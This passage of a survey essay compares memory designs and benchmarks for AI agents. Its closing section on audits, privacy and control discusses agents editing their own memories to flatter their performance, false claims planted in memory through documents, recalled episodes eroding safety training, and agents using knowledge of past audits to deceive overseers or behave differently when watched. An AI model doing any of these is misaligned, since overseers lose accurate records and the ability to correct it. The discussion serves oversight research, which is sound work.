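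Windows have become much longer, and DeepSeek's V4 models of 2026 can read a million tokens. Sessions in LongMemEval-S average about 2,300 tokens. A person who has one such session a day produces

365 × 2,300 ≈ 840,000 tokens

in a year, which just fits. A person who has ten a day fills the window in about six weeks.

Cost becomes a problem sooner than space. Suppose the agent answers one question at the end of each day and rereads everything so far. Over the year it reads

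2,300 × (1 + 2 + … + 365) ≈ 154 million tokens

An agent that reads 1,600 retrieved tokens per question, as Zep does, reads about 584,000 tokens over 365 questions. That is roughly 260 times fewer than rereading the whole history each time, though the agent also uses tokens to build its memory. Software can reduce the computation needed for rereading by saving what the model computed for the unchanged part of the history. Pink and colleagues reply that this saved data becomes impractically large.

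The best current evidence on whether whole histories help agents comes from programming. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took real bug fixes and features from public code projects and matched each with earlier tasks from the same project. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through the earlier tasks in order. It then attempted the new task with its full records of the earlier work in its context window, with notes from one of five memory systems, or with neither.

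The table covers 133 tasks that the agent had failed at least twice in three tries without memory. Each history contained 13 to 35 earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues set the limit of 35 partly because longer histories might not have fitted into the window. "Gained" and "lost" compare each memory with no memory, in percentage points.

| Memory | Solved | Gained | Lost | Steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
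| None | 35.3% | – | – | 185 | – |
| Full records in the window | 39.6% | 11.8 | 7.5 | 113 | 32.9 million |
| Claude-Mem | 42.6% | 12.1 | 4.8 | 181 | 6.2 million |
| A-Mem | 41.6% | 13.2 | 6.9 | 184 | 6.5 million |
| MemOS | 35.3% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 189 | 6.7 million |

Full records took about five times as much input as notes and did not lead to more solved tasks. But across all conditions, agents with full records needed about 34% fewer steps than agents without memory, mostly because they searched and read fewer files. Chen and colleagues suggest that the notes left out the order in which the agent had inspected code, tried things, failed and revised.

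Full records also seemed more sensitive to clutter. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve without memory, records of related work made it fail 0.7% of the time when it would otherwise have succeeded. When the researchers mixed in records of unrelated work, the figure rose to 4.2%. With so few tasks, the size of this effect is uncertain.

A long context window also leaves the model to connect a decision with its reason. In the Tether experiments, models often failed to do this even when they could read the entire store.

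### Keeping the raw log and searching it

The agent can also save everything and look things up as needed. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), an agent whose history has been shortened gets a tool that searches the complete saved log for a text pattern. The tool returns matching lines in chronological order, with their positions in the log and the lines around them. It can also return only the number of matching lines.

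This would suit the developer's question about the March upgrade fairly well. A search for "version 2" should find the return to that version, with the timeout just above it. The count helps with cue overload. If "upgrade" matches 300 lines, the agent can add the server's name to the search before reading any of them. But the tool matches characters, not meanings, so the agent has to guess which words the log contains. A search for "undid" would lead it to the April record about the licence. A capable agent can then try "revert", "rollback" and "back to", which a single similarity search cannot do.

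*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) reports that letting agents control their own searches of raw chat logs rivals structured memory. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* describes one such system, ReFind, which lets the agent limit a search to certain sessions or times and look at the messages around a match. Those controls are contextual cues, and they work only because the log kept the session and time of every message. So raw logs compete with summaries and graphs, but hardly with contextual memory. They may still lack the link between a decision and its reason, as the March log did.

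Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E-mem*, also keep the raw text but have small models read it:

1. The system cuts the history into overlapping segments, which worked best at about 8,000 tokens, and gives each to an *assistant*, a small language model.
2. When a question arrives, an assistant becomes active if the question matches a summary of its segment, resembles the segment in meaning, or shares keywords with it.
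3. Each active assistant reads its segment in full and reports any evidence, with a date.
4. A larger *master* model combines the reports. If they conflict, it prefers the most recent.

On LoCoMo, E-mem scored an F1 of 54.2 with GPT-4o mini as the master. The best competing method scored 45.3, and ordinary similarity search scored 44.7. When the master read the raw segments itself, F1 fell to 38.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the assistants are essential, because a single model loses details in so much text.

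That conclusion may be too strong. F1 here measures word overlap, so it penalises correct answers that are long or worded differently. When Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini exactly the LoCoMo messages that contained the evidence, F1 was only 48.0, but a judging model marked 81.0% of the answers correct. When the model read whole conversations, F1 was 37.8, and the judge still marked 76.7% correct. The models and prompts differed from E-mem's, but evidently most answers can be correct even when F1 is about 38.

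LoCoMo is also too short to test whether E-mem activates the right assistants, because two or three assistants together can read a whole conversation of about 17,000 tokens. A harder test used a stream of 1,600 documents with more than 200,000 tokens. E-mem scored only slightly higher than similarity search with GPT-4o mini (55.8 to 54.0), but the gap was larger with Qwen2.5-14B as the master (54.9 to 48.4).

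E-mem's low token count also calls for caution. Wang and colleagues report an average of 135 tokens per question for the master and 2,271 for the assistants. The assistants' figure is much smaller than one full segment, so it apparently leaves out the stored text they read. In the comparison labelled "long context", the model read separate chunks independently and the system kept the answer with the highest confidence, so it did not test reading the whole history at once.

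### When plain facts are enough

On most days, the agent only has to keep using version 2, and the bare note is enough for that. Nobody asks why it went back to that version. The note also takes little space to store and is quick to read.

There is decent evidence for this view. Stern and Nadel's written scenes did not help with questions about a single session. Mem0, which stores extracted facts, scored 45.1 with GPT-4o mini in the E-mem comparison on LoCoMo, about the same as similarity search over the original text. The strongest support comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured finished work. With the longest histories, Mem0 gained 11.9 points on the hard tasks and lost 6.1, slightly better than full records. Extracted facts apparently contained most of the information that helped the agent solve a task, but not what helped it finish quickly.

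It is hard to estimate how often people need more than the fact itself. More than half of LoCoMo's answerable questions need a single piece of information, but that proportion was a design choice, so it doesn't show what users of a real agent ask. Even if cases that need more are rare, mistakes in them can be serious. In the Tether experiments, agents with only plain facts published most of the objects that had a failure upstream.

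An agent that stores a fact can't predict whether someone will later need its context, and it can't recover that context once the original record is gone. Unused context takes up little more than disk space, as long as it stays out of the context window. This favours a compromise in which the agent reads short facts for everyday work and each fact links to the original record. In the LongMemEval experiments, extracted facts worked better as an aid to finding the original text than as a replacement for it, which also favours this compromise.

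Chen and colleagues also show how agents can fail when they trust a memory too readily. They inspected failures on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. The agents applied an old solution to the wrong component, adopted one whose assumptions did not hold for the new task, extended one further than the task required, or kept to one despite contrary evidence. In each case, the agent did not check whether the conditions of the old decision still applied.

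An agent that has only a bare fact has nothing to check those conditions against. But full records contained nearly all the original circumstances, and agents with full records still lost about as many solutions on the hard tasks as agents with notes, so having the context available did not make them use it. Tether withdraws conclusions automatically, so it does not rely on the agent's judgement to do this.

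### Whether the tests measure binding

The events in a test of binding must share elements, as the three meetings in Rome and Paris do. Otherwise, a single name could be enough to find the right event.

Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2025) built such a test, EpBench, in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*. They defined each event by a time, a place, a person and a content, and had a language model write a chapter about each event. The long book has 196 usable events but only 37 dates, 35 places, 34 people and 34 kinds of content, so nearly all of these details recur. A question can give any combination of the four and ask for the rest. For example, it might name a person and a place and ask for every date on which that person was there. Rajesh and colleagues later tried their workspace on EpBench.

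The scores below are F1 for whole items in an answer, such as dates or names. The columns give the number of events that match the question.

| Model and memory | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the whole book | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, similarity search | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| o1-mini, reading the whole book | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
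| GPT-4o mini, trained on the answers to one-event questions | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The first column shows why a benchmark needs questions with no answer, and why that column should be read alongside the others. o1-mini scored highest there but almost always failed when an event did match, as a model would if it usually reported finding nothing. The trained model showed the opposite pattern and never reported that there was no such event.

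The type of cue also mattered. When a single event matched and the question gave only its content, GPT-4o scored 0.9 whether it read the book or searched it. When the question gave only a date, it scored 1.0 reading the book and 0.3 searching it. The search probably did worse because the system stored each paragraph separately, while the date might appear in only one paragraph of a chapter. Splitting the text separated the event from its date, which is a very simple form of context collapse.

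These models are from 2024, and later systems, such as the workspace of Rajesh and colleagues, have scored higher. *LMEB* (2026) also uses the events to test the embedding models that searches rely on. But the benchmark by Huet and colleagues has lasting limits. Every chapter states its date outright, with no "last week" or "after the party", so an agent with a text search can simply look for the date. Huet and colleagues also point out that they generated the chapters independently, so no event causes another, and the benchmark can't test memory for why an event happened.

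*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) tests memory for order by showing a model or a person two short passages from a book and asking which came first. The researchers recruited 155 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of 7.5 days earlier. With 50-word passages, these readers were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 76% when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart.

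Models that had not seen the books scored below 60%. With a relevant excerpt of up to 2,500 words in the context window, the best model scored 95%, but its score fell to 79% with excerpts of 10,000 to 20,000 words. Further training on the books made no measurable difference. Models using similarity search scored between 55% and 67%, largely because the search returns passages in order of relevance rather than their original order. When the search found the right passages and the researchers put them in book order, one small model reached about 90%.

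These models, too, date from 2024 or earlier. The last result remains more relevant because it shows how much an agent gains from one simple piece of context, the position of a passage. But a memory that numbers its entries can solve the task without linking an event to anything else, so the task tests whether a memory preserves order, not whether context can be used to find an event.

LoCoMo and LongMemEval say even less about binding. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) objects that many of their questions test reasoning as much as memory, so a better language model can look like a better memory. LoCoMo also has these problems:

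- *Wrong answers in the key.* *LazyMem* (2026) found errors in the official answers to 19 of 314 questions, or 6%. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2025), the key gives a character's likely degree as political science or something similar, although he shows his graphic design certificate in the same session.
- *Poor categories.* *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) criticises the uneven mix of question types. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) adds that the category labels in common use don't match the questions, and that several practitioners could not reproduce published scores.
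- *Little room for improvement.* In Shu and colleagues' tests, perfect evidence beat reading everything by only about four points. A memory that saves tokens can still show its value there, but one that improves recall hardly can.

Scores on LongMemEval-S are close to the maximum. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, tested his own company's product twice and got 479 and 475 of 500 questions right. When the judging model scored the same answers again, three verdicts changed. An earlier system's reported score was 478, so the order of the leading systems depends partly on chance. Chanhnourack had also used all 500 questions while developing the product, so these results may not carry over to new questions.

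His most useful finding is that scores depend on the *reader*, the language model that turns retrieved text into an answer. Given the same retrieved text, different readers scored between 93 and 479, though some also had different tools or extra instructions, so the models account for only part of that range. With the same reader, the full system scored 474 and a simpler baseline for selecting sessions scored 454. Published scores for two memories that used different readers are therefore almost useless for judging which memory is better.

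Newer tests measure whether memory improves what an agent does. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a result from one of them, MemoryArena, in which agents that were nearly perfect on LoCoMo failed badly when they had to use memory to guide a series of decisions. *Ground Truth First* also notes that no benchmark's answer key records when each fact was true, although products already store these periods.

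MemDev-Bench tests actions, but agents with free web access solved 93% of its tasks without any memory, often because they found the published fixes. The figure fell to 73% when Chen and colleagues blocked those sources. Their comparison also varies whole memory systems, so it can't attribute a gain to context. RaMem's shuffle test remains more direct evidence, though it covers only time. The same method would work for reasons. Researchers could keep every decision in the memory, attach the reasons to the wrong decisions, and count how many later tasks fail.

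### Audits, privacy and control

A memory of what an agent did and why also helps the people responsible for the agent. DeChant argues that nobody can watch everything a capable agent does, so overseers will depend on its records. Explaining why an agent acted starts with an accurate history of what it did. He would also like the records to include internal states such as goals, but the agent's written reasoning is a doubtful source for those.

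The same records can expose people. DeChant imagines a household robot that one family member uses to spy on the others, a company that mines its customers' agents for commercial information, and a government that searches them for signs of political organising. Context makes this worse, because the reason for a fact is often more sensitive than the fact. It is harmless for a shared calendar to show that Priya wants meetings in the morning, but if it also gives the reason, that she picks up her son at two, a stranger can learn where she will be and with whom.

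DeChant proposes four principles: people should be able to understand an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The last principle is needed partly because an agent that reports on its own performance could otherwise edit its memories to make its work look better, rather than improving the work.

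A plain text log that the surrounding software writes can satisfy all four of these principles. Zep and DiscernMem let a language model end old facts or rewrite lessons, which breaks the fourth principle unless an untouched original remains. Tether comes closer because it withdraws stored verdicts without rewriting them. Of the designs above, consolidation fits worst, because a user can't detach an episode once training has spread it through a model. DeChant notes that methods for removing information from trained models are not yet reliable.

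Deleting a memory is hard even in an external store. If Priya asks the agent to forget about her son, the agent has to find the original message, the entry in the graph, any summary that mentions him and every conclusion based on information about him. Provenance and derivation links make that search possible, which is a privacy argument for keeping them. But a record that users can delete freely is poor evidence in an audit, since the person who made a bad decision may delete the record of it. A log could record that someone deleted an entry, and when, without keeping its content.

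Another hazard is that an agent stores what it reads, so someone who controls a document or message may be able to place a false claim in its memory. Provenance helps the agent treat such a record as somebody's claim, but it is not a complete defence because a false record can come with a convincing date and reason. DeChant also worries that a collection of recalled episodes could weaken a model's safety training, by accident or by design, much as a long series of harmful examples in a prompt can.

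DeChant's remaining concern is that an agent could use knowledge of its own past to deceive people. To keep up a deception for weeks, an agent must remember what it did and what it told people. An agent that remembered earlier safety audits might also learn when they tend to happen or what they cover, and behave differently during them. His evidence on deception is weak. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But that scratchpad served a single task, so the result is better evidence about reasoning than about memory of past events.

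He also points out that this knowledge is unusually easy to control. An agent with internet access can find almost any public fact, but its own history exists only where someone stores it. Auditors can therefore keep a complete log that the agent can't search, and let it retrieve only what its work requires. Records of past audits are easy to withhold because the agent rarely needs them. The record of the failed test in March is harder to withhold, because an agent that can't see its own mistakes will probably repeat them.
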